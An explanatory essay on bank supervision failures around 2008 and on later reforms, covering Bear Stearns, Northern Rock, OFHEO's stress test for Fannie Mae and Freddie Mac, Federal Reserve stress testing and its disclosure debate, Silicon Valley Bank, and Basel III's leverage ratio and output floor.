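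The VaR figures also had little influence inside the firm. Traders apparently hedged with their own models, while the SEC received numbers from the risk managers' models. Kyle concluded that Bear Stearns used VaR more for regulatory reporting than for its own decisions. Basel II's use test was meant to prevent this.

In 2006 the firm's business was moving into mortgages, but its risk managers' expertise was in exotic derivatives. The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders, which helped them communicate but made it harder for them to disagree with the traders. Key risk managers left when the firm most needed to rethink its mortgage models. According to Kyle, the reviews should have taken place before subprime losses broke out in February 2007. They were still unfinished when the firm collapsed 13 months later.

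Between April and June 2006, the staff also looked into problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary. In Kyle's opinion, they identified precisely the kinds of risk that turned into the American subprime crisis within a year. But they did not ask the firm to add a subprime collapse to its stress tests or to hold fewer subprime loans. The auditors found no record of the two sides discussing the worst case, in which buyers disappear while the mortgages go bad. In late 2007, Bear Stearns developed a scenario for a recession led by falling house prices. By then it could hardly sell its mortgage securities and could only look for ways to hedge them.

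Bear Stearns's loan to the hedge fund shows how a firm can take on a risk without holding capital for it. Suppose a bank lends a fund 95 million dollars against securities worth 100 million, and the fund owns nothing else. If the securities fall to 80 million, the bank loses 15 million. If they rise to 120 million, the fund repays the 95 million and keeps the rest. The bank bears almost all the risk of owning the securities. Kyle argued that the spirit of Basel II therefore required the bank to hold at least as much capital as if it had bought the securities for the amount of the loan. In mid-2007, Bear Stearns may have held less capital against its loan than this standard required. It eventually took over much of the fund's remaining portfolio and wrote down its value.

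### Within the rules until the run

Throughout its time in the programme, including its last week, Bear Stearns reported more capital than the programme's benchmark. The benchmark was a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 10%, which a very highly leveraged firm can meet if its risk weights are low. A firm whose assets are 33 times its equity has about 3 million dollars of equity for every 100 million of assets, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would wipe out the equity. If equity is its only capital, the firm still meets the benchmark as long as that 100 million counts as less than about 30 million after risk weighting, which is an average risk weight just under 30%.

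The SEC had added a liquidity rule that went beyond Basel II. Each firm had to be able to survive for a year without unsecured loans, which are backed only by the borrower's promise to repay. The SEC and the British regulator agreed that Bear Stearns had to hold at least $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities. The firm held $7.6 billion in May 2007 and $21 billion in early March 2008.

The rule assumed that a firm in trouble could still borrow against good collateral. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and many lenders refused to renew even secured loans. According to the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, some refused even when the collateral was agency securities worth more than the loan. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress later set up, reported that the firm had only about 2 billion dollars of liquidity left by the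 evening of Thursday 13 March. The firm therefore dropped below its minimum only when the run was almost over. On Friday it survived on emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on Sunday it agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan.

The SEC's rules, like every other regulator's, had not accounted for the possibility that secured lending could disappear. Bear Stearns had come closer to anticipating this. From November 2006 it tried to arrange secured credit that lenders had committed to in advance, and it tracked its cash over 60 days, a more realistic length for a crisis than a year. The Inspector General inferred that the firm did not expect secured loans to be available automatically under stress. But the same effort increased its reliance on secured lenders, who later withdrew their funding.

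The firm's bond yields were also a warning. By March 2008, a ten-year bond the firm had recently issued at 3.62 percentage points above Treasury yields was trading at 4.60 points above them. Investors evidently doubted that the firm had enough capital, whatever ratio it reported. Kyle found no evidence that the SEC's staff had pressed the firm to raise more capital before March 2008, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008.

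### The SEC's defence

The auditors did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed. They said they had no specific evidence that any of the deficiencies contributed to it, and they did not recalculate the firm's capital or liquidity figures. A proper review of the mortgage models might have changed little, because most of the industry's models were wrong in similar ways.

The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed. It said the auditors had treated informal staff notes as settled conclusions and had not interviewed senior managers at the division or at Bear Stearns. It also said Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff. The Inspector General replied that the auditors had spoken with the division's management every week for five months, and that the division had left two sets of written questions unanswered. The division still accepted 20 of the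 23 recommendations addressed to it.

The division's argument on the substance was more persuasive. It compared capital and liquidity rules to flood defences, writing that international standards had called for an eight-foot levee and the SEC had built a ten-foot one, but the surge reached fifteen feet. By the time the audit appeared, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, the government had rescued the insurer AIG, and IndyMac, a bank with a different regulator, had failed. Defects in one small SEC programme cannot explain all of these events. But the comparison addresses only how strict the standards were, not why the staff let a firm expand in mortgages while its mortgage models went unreviewed.

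The two sides also disagreed about whether the 2004 rule had removed a limit on leverage. Lee Pickard, a former head of the same division, had argued in August 2008 that the old rules capped a broker-dealer's debt at 12 times its capital and that removing the cap let the investment banks borrow too much. The division answered that the cap belonged to one of two methods in the old rule. The large broker-dealers used the other, available since 1975, which required capital of at least 2% of certain amounts owed by customers. It restrained borrowing indirectly, through charges on the firm's own trading positions. Neither method applied to parent companies, including Bear Stearns' parent, whose leverage reached 33 to 1.

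The division was probably right about the cap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, later found that some of the investment banks had been as highly leveraged in 1998 as in 2006. The 2004 rule did loosen the broker-dealers' requirements in another way, by replacing fixed charges on trading positions with charges from the firms' own models. The SEC expected these charges, which are deducted from capital, to fall by about 40% on average. It also set no leverage limit for the parent companies, which it was overseeing for the first time.

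### The same pattern at other regulators

The SEC was short of staff and had doubtful authority, but similar problems appear in the files of the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which had far more examiners and clear legal powers. The GAO reviewed examination papers from 2006 to 2008 for a small number of large institutions, which the law prevented it from naming. Williams (2009) presented the results to a Senate subcommittee in *Financial Regulation*.

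Examiners had found many weaknesses before the summer of 2007. Some firms had no way to review risk across the whole company, and some had not tested the assumptions in their models, such as how likely a borrower was to default. Examiners let at least one firm keep using untested models and did not lower their overall assessment of its risk management. In 2006 the Federal Reserve compared stress testing at several large banks. None had a programme that covered all its major financial risks together, and none had tested a scenario bad enough to make it insolvent. The GAO found no case in which such findings led regulators to push a firm aggressively.

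Although the sample was too small to represent all large banks, it shows that more staff and clearer powers did not guarantee a forceful response. Regulators told the GAO that they had not fully appreciated what the weaknesses meant for the firms or the financial system. One regulator said it was hard to identify every weakness until the crisis put the risk management systems under stress.

In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) approved Northern Rock's internal model shortly before the bank failed. Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets, and by 2007 only about a quarter of its funding came from retail depositors. On 29 June 2007 the FSA gave it permission to calculate capital for its loans under the advanced version of Basel II. The bank expected this to leave it with surplus capital, and on 25 July it announced a 30% increase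 in its interim dividend. Markets for its kind of borrowing froze in August. On 14 September, eleven weeks after the approval, depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their money.

The approved model estimated mortgage losses, but Northern Rock ran out of funding before such losses could threaten it. As at Bear Stearns, the capital calculation covered a different risk from the one that brought the firm down. The mortgage figures were not entirely reliable either. In 2010 the FSA fined three former executives over arrears statistics that left out about 1,900 loans.

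The FSA's internal auditors published a review of its supervision of Northern Rock in March 2008. In early 2006 the regulator had assessed the bank, given it no programme for reducing risks, and scheduled the next full assessment for three years later, the longest interval it used. The auditors criticised the staff for failing to press the bank's managers on how their business would cope if market conditions changed. They also found that too few people were assigned to the bank and that their own managers oversaw them too little. The bank's published accounts showed its reliance on market funding, so the staff did not need confidential information to raise the issue.

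### How a finding comes to nothing

Regulators told the GAO that they had not acted forcefully because the firms were in a strong financial position and their managers had presented plans for change. Both are sensible things for an examiner to consider, but strong earnings are poor evidence about the risks that worried the examiners. Until a rare disaster comes, a bank's profits look the same whether it has managed the risk well or has only been lucky so far.

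Once a firm promises an improvement, regulators also lose their reason to press further, even if nobody checks that the firm follows through. The SEC's monitors recorded problems in emails and monthly memos but had no system for tracking them. When the auditors picked 20 problems and asked how the firms had resolved them, the staff had to do detailed research to answer in some cases. Without such tracking, Bear Stearns could still be working on its mortgage models years after it was told of their problems.

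Pressing harder was also personally difficult for examiners. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had overseen large banks. He and his colleagues heard from staff who were reluctant to contradict their superiors or the banks. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture, in which a regulator comes to see matters as the firms do, can happen without bribery or the hope of a job, because examiners depend on a bank's managers for information and meet them more often than they meet anyone who would suffer if the bank failed. Beim also found that the search for consensus inside the New York Fed slowed and weakened its decisions.

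Richard Spillenkothen, who directed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Board from 1991 to 2006, described pressure from above in a memoir he submitted to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010. He wrote that supervisors understood they could look heavy-handed, restrict lending or conflict with the Federal Reserve's public position if they acted before weaknesses appeared in a bank's results. Under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, the Federal Reserve's position was that markets disciplined banks better than officials could.

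*Shifting Downward*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking paper by two other former Federal Reserve employees, describes the same change of culture. It contrasts the years during and after the 1990s with the period when William Taylor, a tough supervisor, rose to lead the division and gave it influence in the Board's internal politics. Former insiders can remember the past too favorably, and Beim's interviews were anonymous. Still, these accounts come from people at different levels and agree that examiners expected little support for a confrontation.

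The same behaviour continued after the crisis. The Federal Reserve cited Beim's work again when it reviewed its oversight of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that failed in March 2023. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes the passage, which refers to "an excessive risk aversion and deference". Examiners had been preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to make the bank correct its weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

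The rules also did not force regulators to act. An investment bank had to notify the SEC if its capital ratio fell below 10%, but above that level SEC staff had to decide for themselves that something was wrong and defend the decision. Under Basel II, regulators were supposed to step in early and to expect banks to hold more than the minimum capital, but the rules did not specify which facts should lead them to do so. The Inspector General recommended identifying such facts in advance, such as a credit downgrade or a high yield on the firm's bonds, and requiring more capital when they occurred, even if the reported ratio looked healthy.

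Officials at the SEC disagreed about whether they could have forced Bear Stearns to act. Cox blamed the programme's voluntary basis, saying that firms' freedom to leave at any time weakened the SEC's mandate. The division under him insisted that it had always had broad authority to make a firm raise capital or shrink. Kyle observed that the staff had acted as though they lacked this authority while the ratio stayed above 10%. The threat to leave was also weaker than Cox implied, because a firm that left would have needed another group-wide regulator to satisfy the European Union.

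Some firms, however, could choose their regulator. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, changed its type of banking licence, which moved it from the OCC and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision. That agency was funded by fees from the firms it regulated and had a reputation for being less strict. An agency that can lose a large firm, and its fees, has a reason to avoid being the strictest, although no one can identify that motive directly from an examination file.

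### Missing information or weak incentives

The reluctance of examiners matters more because the danger could be seen in time, and the best evidence of this comes from the firms themselves. In March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of regulators from five countries, published its comparison of large financial firms after the first losses. It found that some firms had noticed the growing risk in mortgage securities by mid-2006. This gave them as much as a year to study the risk and to sell or hedge their positions while that was still affordable.

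These firms shared management practices rather than a superior formula. Their managers compared several measures of risk, questioned the assumptions behind them and passed information quickly between trading desks and top management. They also charged each business for the cash it might need in an emergency, which made it expensive to build up assets that would be hard to fund.

A regulator with access to all of these firms could have noticed that some were selling what others were still buying. That would have been a reason to ask the buyers for their evidence, even though it would not have shown who was right. According to Williams, no regulator systematically looked across the large firms for dangers to the whole system. When regulators did examine several firms on the same subject, they did not consistently use the results to look for such dangers.

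Good and bad firms look easier to tell apart in hindsight than they were at the time. In March 2008 some observers credited Lehman Brothers' managers with saving the firm by communicating skilfully with its trading partners. The Inspector General cited this as a contrast to Bear Stearns in a report published ten days after Lehman went bankrupt.

In *Guardians of Finance* (2012), James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine argue that regulators in several countries knew their policies were encouraging dangerous risks, had the power to change them and chose not to. They reject the view that the crisis was mainly an accident that regulators could not foresee. They compare regulators to football referees, who tend to favour the home team because they hear its crowd. The financial industry influences regulators in a similar way, since it follows every decision closely while the public rarely notices.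 They propose a separate body of experts, the Sentinel, whose only powers would be to demand information and publish its assessment of the regulators' work.

This argument fits some of the failures better than others. It does not explain why the liquidity rules assumed that secured loans would remain available. Banks, investors and regulators all accepted that assumption, and a braver examiner applying the same rules would have reached the same conclusion. Nor could an examiner have proved in 2006 that house prices would fall across the country. On both points, regulators were limited mainly by a lack of information.

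Other steps would have been justified whether or not a crisis followed. The SEC could have finished its inspections before approving the firms and checked whether Bear Stearns had kept its promises. It could have told the firm to review its mortgage models before buying more mortgages. The FSA could have asked Northern Rock what it would do if markets stopped lending. Nobody has shown that the regulators lacked the information to take these steps. Small teams and unclear responsibilities explain some of the SEC's omissions, but both were partly the agency's own choice.

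Examiners also have incentives not to act. Danielsson and Uthemann put the frequency of crises in a typical rich country at one year in 43, so an examiner who spends five years on a bank has only about a one in nine chance of seeing a crisis there. An examiner who makes the bank give up profitable business will therefore probably appear to have been wrong, while one who accepts the bank's plan for improvement will usually appear to have been right. If a crisis does come, the second examiner can point out that colleagues at other agencies did the same. Better data would do little to change these incentives, because a warning causes the examiner trouble immediately, while its benefit usually goes to other people years later.

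Greenspan gave both explanations to a US House committee on 23 October 2008. He blamed risk models that relied on data from the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria. He argued that capital requirements would have been much higher if banks had fitted the models to periods of stress. But he also admitted that he had expected lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders, and that he was "in a state of shocked disbelief" that it had not. That expectation had made deference seem reasonable, because if a firm's owners would lose the most from a bad model, an examiner who found an unreviewed model could leave the firm to fix the problem.

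## What happened when regulators ran their own models

A regulator that distrusts a firm's estimates can calculate the risks itself. The firm then has no estimate to distort, and examiners can ask for more capital without first persuading its modellers. If delegation was the main fault before 2008, a regulator with its own model should have done better than the SEC or the FSA. From 2002 one such regulator, the US Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test of its own design to set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both companies reported more than enough capital in every quarter until the summer of 2008, and the government took control of them that September.

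### OFHEO's scenario and equations

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payments to investors in securities backed by those loans. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created their regulator, OFHEO, and required it to build a stress test for the two companies, which took almost a decade. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covers 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business.

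Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten bad years, plus 30% for management and operational failures. The law specified large rises and falls in interest rates. For mortgage losses, OFHEO had to find the worst record of any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the American population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and based its house-price path on an overlapping region between 1984 and 1993. On that path, prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fall, ending 11% below their peak.

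The equations turned this scenario into defaults. In each quarter a borrower can default, repay early or carry on paying, and the probability of default is

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^E)

where D is a score for default and E a score for early repayment. The default score adds up coefficients for features of the loan, such as its age, its original size relative to the house's value, and whether the buyer was an investor. One feature is the probability that the house is now worth less than the loan:

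PNEQ = N( ln(B / V) / σ )

B is the balance owed, V is the house's value estimated from a regional price index, and σ measures how widely individual prices spread around that index. For a borrower who owes 80% of the house's value, with σ at 10%, the formula gives a probability of 1.3%. The probability rises to 14% if prices fall by 11%, and to 40% if they fall by 18%, roughly the national decline after 2006. Under OFHEO's published coefficients, the ratio of defaults to continuing loans becomes about four times as high after the 11% fall and eleven times as high after the 18% fall.

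OFHEO fitted the coefficients to a sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997, using their records up to 1999, and never refitted them. By 2008 the newest loan in the data was more than ten years old.

### Enough capital until the rescue

The law also set a fixed minimum for capital of 2.5% of the assets each company owned plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed. The stress test almost never required more. At Freddie Mac, it required less than 2% of assets throughout the period from 2003 to 2007, while the fixed minimum ranged from 3% to 4.5%. Both companies reported capital above both requirements in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. These reports depended on the companies' own accounts. In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its books, and the corrected figures showed that it had fallen short of the fixed minimum in 2002 and 2003.

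Respected outsiders trusted the test. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". At the end of March 2008, when house prices were already falling, the test still showed that the companies had far more capital than they needed. Rescuing the companies eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion, about 3.6% of the value of all the mortgages they owned or guaranteed.

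The mild scenario was only part of the problem. When Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's equations the actual path of house prices and interest rates, the equations still predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. The relationship between borrowing and default had changed. In the old data, loans above 90% of the house's value were four times as likely to default as those below 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

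Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the equations every quarter on the latest seven years of loans, as OFHEO could have done. This alone halved the forecasting errors after 2006. A third version added local unemployment and county house prices, which improved the forecasts most, and credit scores and documentation of income, which hardly helped. The table compares the estimated losses over the ten-year stress, after fee income, with the 0.45% minimum for guarantees.

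| Version of the model | Loss passes 0.45% under OFHEO's scenario | Estimated loss at the rescue | Result with the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | Passes 0.45% in late 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% | Passes 0.45% almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Late 2007 | About 3.7% | Already 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006 |

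Until the start of 2008, the published version of OFHEO's model implied that fees alone would cover the losses of a very bad decade. With routine updates, the warning would have come nine months earlier. To get two years' notice, OFHEO would also have needed a scenario as bad as the crisis. Frame and colleagues do not fault it for lacking one, because a rule strict enough to prevent every failure may cost more than it saves.

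Even the best version implausibly implies that the two companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital. This is because the test covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2002, the GAO had advised against including future loans, arguing that any assumption about them would be speculative. So the better model would have revealed the problem late, when the companies could have responded only by raising huge sums or cutting back their purchases in a falling market.

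### What a fixed public formula rewards

OFHEO's failure to update its test had a legal cause. The 1992 law required it to publish the test, take public comment on it, and specify it so fully that anyone with the data could run it, so any material change meant another round of proposals and comments. OFHEO printed every equation and coefficient in the government's official register. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box" because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements.

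A company that can run the regulator's formula can see which risks it misses, and has the same incentive to take them on as banks had under Basel I's fixed weights. OFHEO's equations did not include whether a borrower had a steady job and a long record of repayment. A loan to someone with neither could therefore earn a higher fee without requiring more capital, and a company could fill its books with such loans without misreporting anything.

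The evidence that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did this on a large scale is modest. Loans with little or no documentation grew from almost none of their recorded holdings to around 10% by early 2005, but this may only be because lenders began to report documentation. Credit scores on new loans fell only slightly. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management, though investors' belief that the government stood behind the companies also reduced that incentive.

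OFHEO was also politically weak, so it is hard to attribute its failure to disclosure alone. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. After it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, legislators made its 2005 budget conditional on replacing its director. These pressures gave OFHEO reason to leave a lenient formula alone even if it could have changed the formula in secret.

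### The Federal Reserve's test of 2009

The next official stress test came in the middle of the crisis. By early 2009, investors could not tell which large banks were solvent and assumed the worst about all of them. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve designed a test of the 19 largest that assumed a deeper recession than forecasters expected and a further severe fall in house prices. The banks supplied data and loss estimates. Examiners challenged the banks' assumptions and applied loss rates from the regulators' own models. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that ten banks needed a combined 75 billion dollars of additional capital, and that nine of them raised it from private sources within six months.

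Michael Barr is not a neutral judge, because he worked at the Treasury at the time and later led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve. But Frame and colleagues, who criticize OFHEO severely, also describe the 2009 test as widely credible. It was credible partly because the regulators published results for each bank, which gave investors information they lacked, and partly because the Treasury had money ready for any bank that failed to raise capital. Without that backstop, announcing that a bank was short of capital could have started a run on it, and investors would have suspected the regulators of hiding bad results. The test alone therefore does not explain the recovery in bank shares. The regulators in 2009 also had an easier task than OFHEO, because they were measuring losses in a crisis that had already begun.

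The Federal Reserve made the exercise annual in 2011. Banks provide detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Federal Reserve's own models now calculate most of the projected losses, so a bank can no longer reduce those losses by assigning its borrowers lower default probabilities. The scenarios also counter optimism in good years, because unemployment in them always peaks at 10% or more.

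Since 2020 regulators have used the result to set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is part of its capital requirement. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year's planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If the ratio drops from 12% to 9% in the scenario and dividends would use another 0.5%, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5% of risk-weighted assets on top of its basic minimum.

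### Secret models or public ones

The Federal Reserve had published its scenarios and a general description of its models, but not enough for a bank to calculate its result in advance. Barr compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions. Even without full disclosure, some banks improved their results in the late 2010s by buying short-term hedges that paid out in a recession like the one in the scenario. Because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, the hedges were cheap, but they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have protected the banks poorly in a real downturn, because they would have become too expensive to renew. Examiners eventually dealt with the practice. Secrecy therefore gave incomplete protection, though a bank that knew every coefficient could have improved its results much more.

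The case for disclosure starts with the fact that the buffer is legally binding, and American agencies normally publish a binding rule in draft and answer objections before applying it. A bank whose requirement depends on an unpublished model cannot show that the model is wrong. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The journal's publisher was among the trade associations that sued the Federal Reserve over the test in December 2024. Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that the models had never faced the rigorous testing that public comment would provide, as American Banker reported in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. This is a serious point, since examiners would hardly accept a bank's claim that its model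 was too sensitive for outsiders to check.

On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comment on them, on later changes and on each year's scenarios. Barr cast the only vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that the models would stagnate, as OFHEO's had, and that comments would push them toward lower requirements, because banks would object only to changes that raised their own. He calculated that proposed changes to three groups of loss models would have raised projected capital by about 115 billion dollars in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected changes to the revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would use banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which would again give them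 a reason to be optimistic.

OFHEO's history supports Barr's warning about stagnation but is weaker evidence on whether a stronger agency would allow it. The history also gives his opponents limited support. Frame and colleagues could rebuild the model and find its faults because OFHEO had published it, but they did so years after the rescue.

Barr proposes separating the test from the capital requirement. Fixed rules would set the buffer high enough to replace what the test now adds. The Federal Reserve could then vary its scenarios and keep its models private without denying banks due process. The drawback is that the requirement would fit each bank less closely.

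### The new rules of 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 so it could correct its models in response to the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had predicted, although a freeze during one transition year is weak evidence about the permanent process. The 2026 test went ahead, largely with the 2025 models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital, and the results did not change their requirements.

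The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September, by a vote of six to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. They closely follow the proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report, sets out the main changes:

- The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and the rules fix the models for the 2027 test.
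- Banks with large trading businesses face two market shocks instead of one, and the worse result counts.
- From 2028 the buffer uses the average of a bank's last two test results.

The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially changing their total. Averaging alone would halve the swings if each year's result were unrelated to the last. Averaging also delays the response to real changes. If a bank takes on more risk and the projected fall in its capital ratio rises from two percentage points to four, its buffer reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

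### Silicon Valley Bank

The choice of scenario matters at least as much as the choice of model, though the dispute over models can distract from it. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were mainly technology companies and their investors. When interest rates were very low, the bank invested much of their money in long-term government-backed bonds. Borrowers were almost certain to repay, but the bonds would lose value if rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%.

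Interest rates rose steeply in 2022. At the end of that year, Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed about 15 billion dollars of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against about 16 billion of equity. The bank's capital ratio looked healthy because the rules let it leave out such losses until it sold the bonds. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the limit for deposit insurance, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of 1.8 billion dollars on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew 42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

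The Federal Reserve's scenarios would not have revealed the danger. Their designers had modelled them on severe recessions, in which central banks usually cut interest rates, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling rates. The same ten-year bond gains about 7% if yields drop to 0.75%, so a test using such a scenario would have shown the bank profiting from the bonds that ruined it. The bank had grown so fast that its first official test was not due until 2024, so the scenarios were not why the danger went unnoticed, but taking part would probably have made the bank look safer.

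The Federal Reserve has since explored other scenarios, including one that combines recession with inflation, but it does not use them to set capital requirements. In the main scenario for 2026, interest rates still fall and banks gain on their securities (Federal Reserve 2026).

Examiners found the problem without the test but, as at Bear Stearns, were slow to act on it. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, they noted weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. In the meantime, the bank broke its internal limits on this risk. It responded by changing a model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds it held.

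### One model for every bank

When an official model understates a risk, every bank that the model governs is short of capital at the same time, whereas a single bank's error may leave the others sound. If 20 banks use separate models that each have a one in five chance of seriously understating losses, and the errors are independent, half or more of the banks will be wrong together only about once in 400 cases. If all 20 use one official model with the same chance of error, they will all be wrong in one case out of five, even though the average number of weak banks is four either way.

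In *Math Gone Mad*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the economist Kevin Dowd (2014) argues that the Federal Reserve's stress tests suppress differences between banks' methods and expose the whole system to the Fed's blind spots. He adds that the Fed's forecasting record gives no reason to trust it with the task. On 16 July 2008 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told a House committee that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "adequately capitalized", less than two months before the government rescued them. Dowd wants Congress to bar regulators from modelling risk and to impose a simple capital standard.

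Barr also fears what he calls a "model monoculture", but he thinks disclosing the regulator's models would cause it. Once banks can run those models themselves, he expects them to spend less on their own models and to crowd into assets that look safe under the regulator's. Dowd thinks the danger exists even if the models stay secret, because banks imitate the regulator's methods to avoid unpleasant surprises.

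The arithmetic overstates the loss from giving up banks' own models, because those models were never independent. Before 2008 firms used the same data, methods and rating agencies, and they all had a reason to underestimate risk. An official model at least removes that reason. Banks still project their own losses alongside the Federal Reserve's projections, which preserves some variety if they take the work seriously. Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could restrict a bank's payments to shareholders because the bank's own analysis was poor, even if the official model showed enough capital. It gave up that power when it introduced the stress capital buffer.

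## Rules that limit reliance on a firm's model

Regulators can accept a bank's model instead of using their own and still limit how far its results reduce the capital requirement. The Basel Committee mostly did this after 2008 in Basel III, a set of rules it published in stages between 2010 and 2019. Each new limit addresses a particular failure of the earlier rules, and most also give banks a new reason to change what they own or how they report it.

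### The leverage ratio as a backstop

Basel II left national authorities to decide whether to set a minimum leverage ratio. Basel III requires a ratio of at least 3% and counts some commitments that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet. The calculation uses no estimate of risk, so a bank cannot improve its ratio by lowering its estimate of a default probability.

The table uses the same bank as before, which owns 200 million euros of government bonds, 400 million of mortgages and 400 million of company loans. It compares the bank's two capital requirements as the bank's estimates and assets change. It leaves out the extra buffers in the actual rules and the narrower definition of capital that those rules use for the leverage ratio.

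| Situation | Risk-weighted total (millions) | 8% of that total | 3% of all exposures | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 1988 accord | 600 | 48.0 | 30 | 48.0 |
| The bank's own estimates | 356 | 28.5 | 30 | 30.0 |
| Loss given default on company loans halved | 217 | 17.4 | 30 | 30.0 |
| The same, with all government bonds replaced by company loans | 287 | 22.9 | 30 | 30.0 |

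Without the leverage ratio, halving the loss estimate would save the bank 11 million of capital. With it, the bank saves nothing.

The drawback appears in the last row, where the bank sells its safest assets and lends the money to companies but needs no more capital. A 3% leverage ratio sets the requirement whenever the average risk weight is below 37.5% (3 divided by 8). Below that point, riskier assets pay more interest but require no extra capital.

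In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found that European banks near the limit responded to the leverage ratio by moving into somewhat riskier assets, but that their additional capital more than made up for the added risk. The ratio also discourages safe business that earns little, such as trading government bonds. The Federal Reserve exempted US government bonds from its version for a year during the pandemic, and in November 2025 American regulators lowered the requirement for the largest banks partly for this reason.

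The ratio also depends on which assets accountants count. At the end of the first and second quarters of 2008, Lehman Brothers recorded some short-term borrowing as sales of securities. According to its bankruptcy examiner, this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet just when the firm reported its leverage.

Three per cent is also a low minimum. Bear Stearns had assets of about 33 times its equity, a leverage ratio of almost exactly 3%. The limit might have stopped the firm from growing further, but it would not have required much more capital than the firm had.

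### The output floor

The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in December 2017, limits the benefit a bank can get from its models as a whole. The bank calculates its risk-weighted total twice, once with its models and once with the regulator's standard weights, and then uses

risk-weighted total = the larger of (a) the modelled total and (b) 72.5% × the standard total

The standard weights under Basel III are 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating and 30% for a mortgage worth 60% to 80% of the house's value. If all the bank's loans are of these kinds, its standard total is 400 + 120 = 520 million, and the floor is 377 million. Its own models give 356 million, so the floor raises its required capital from 28.5 million to 30.2 million. If the bank halves its loss estimate for company loans, the modelled total drops to 217 million, but the requirement stays at 30.2 million.

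A bank above the floor still gains from underestimating risk until it reaches the floor. The German banks that reported lower default probabilities on loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates had an average risk weight of 49% on those loans. If none of the borrowers had a rating, a floor on those loans alone would have raised the average to 72.5%. The actual floor applies to the whole bank, so a bank can offset very low estimates in one portfolio with cautious ones in another.

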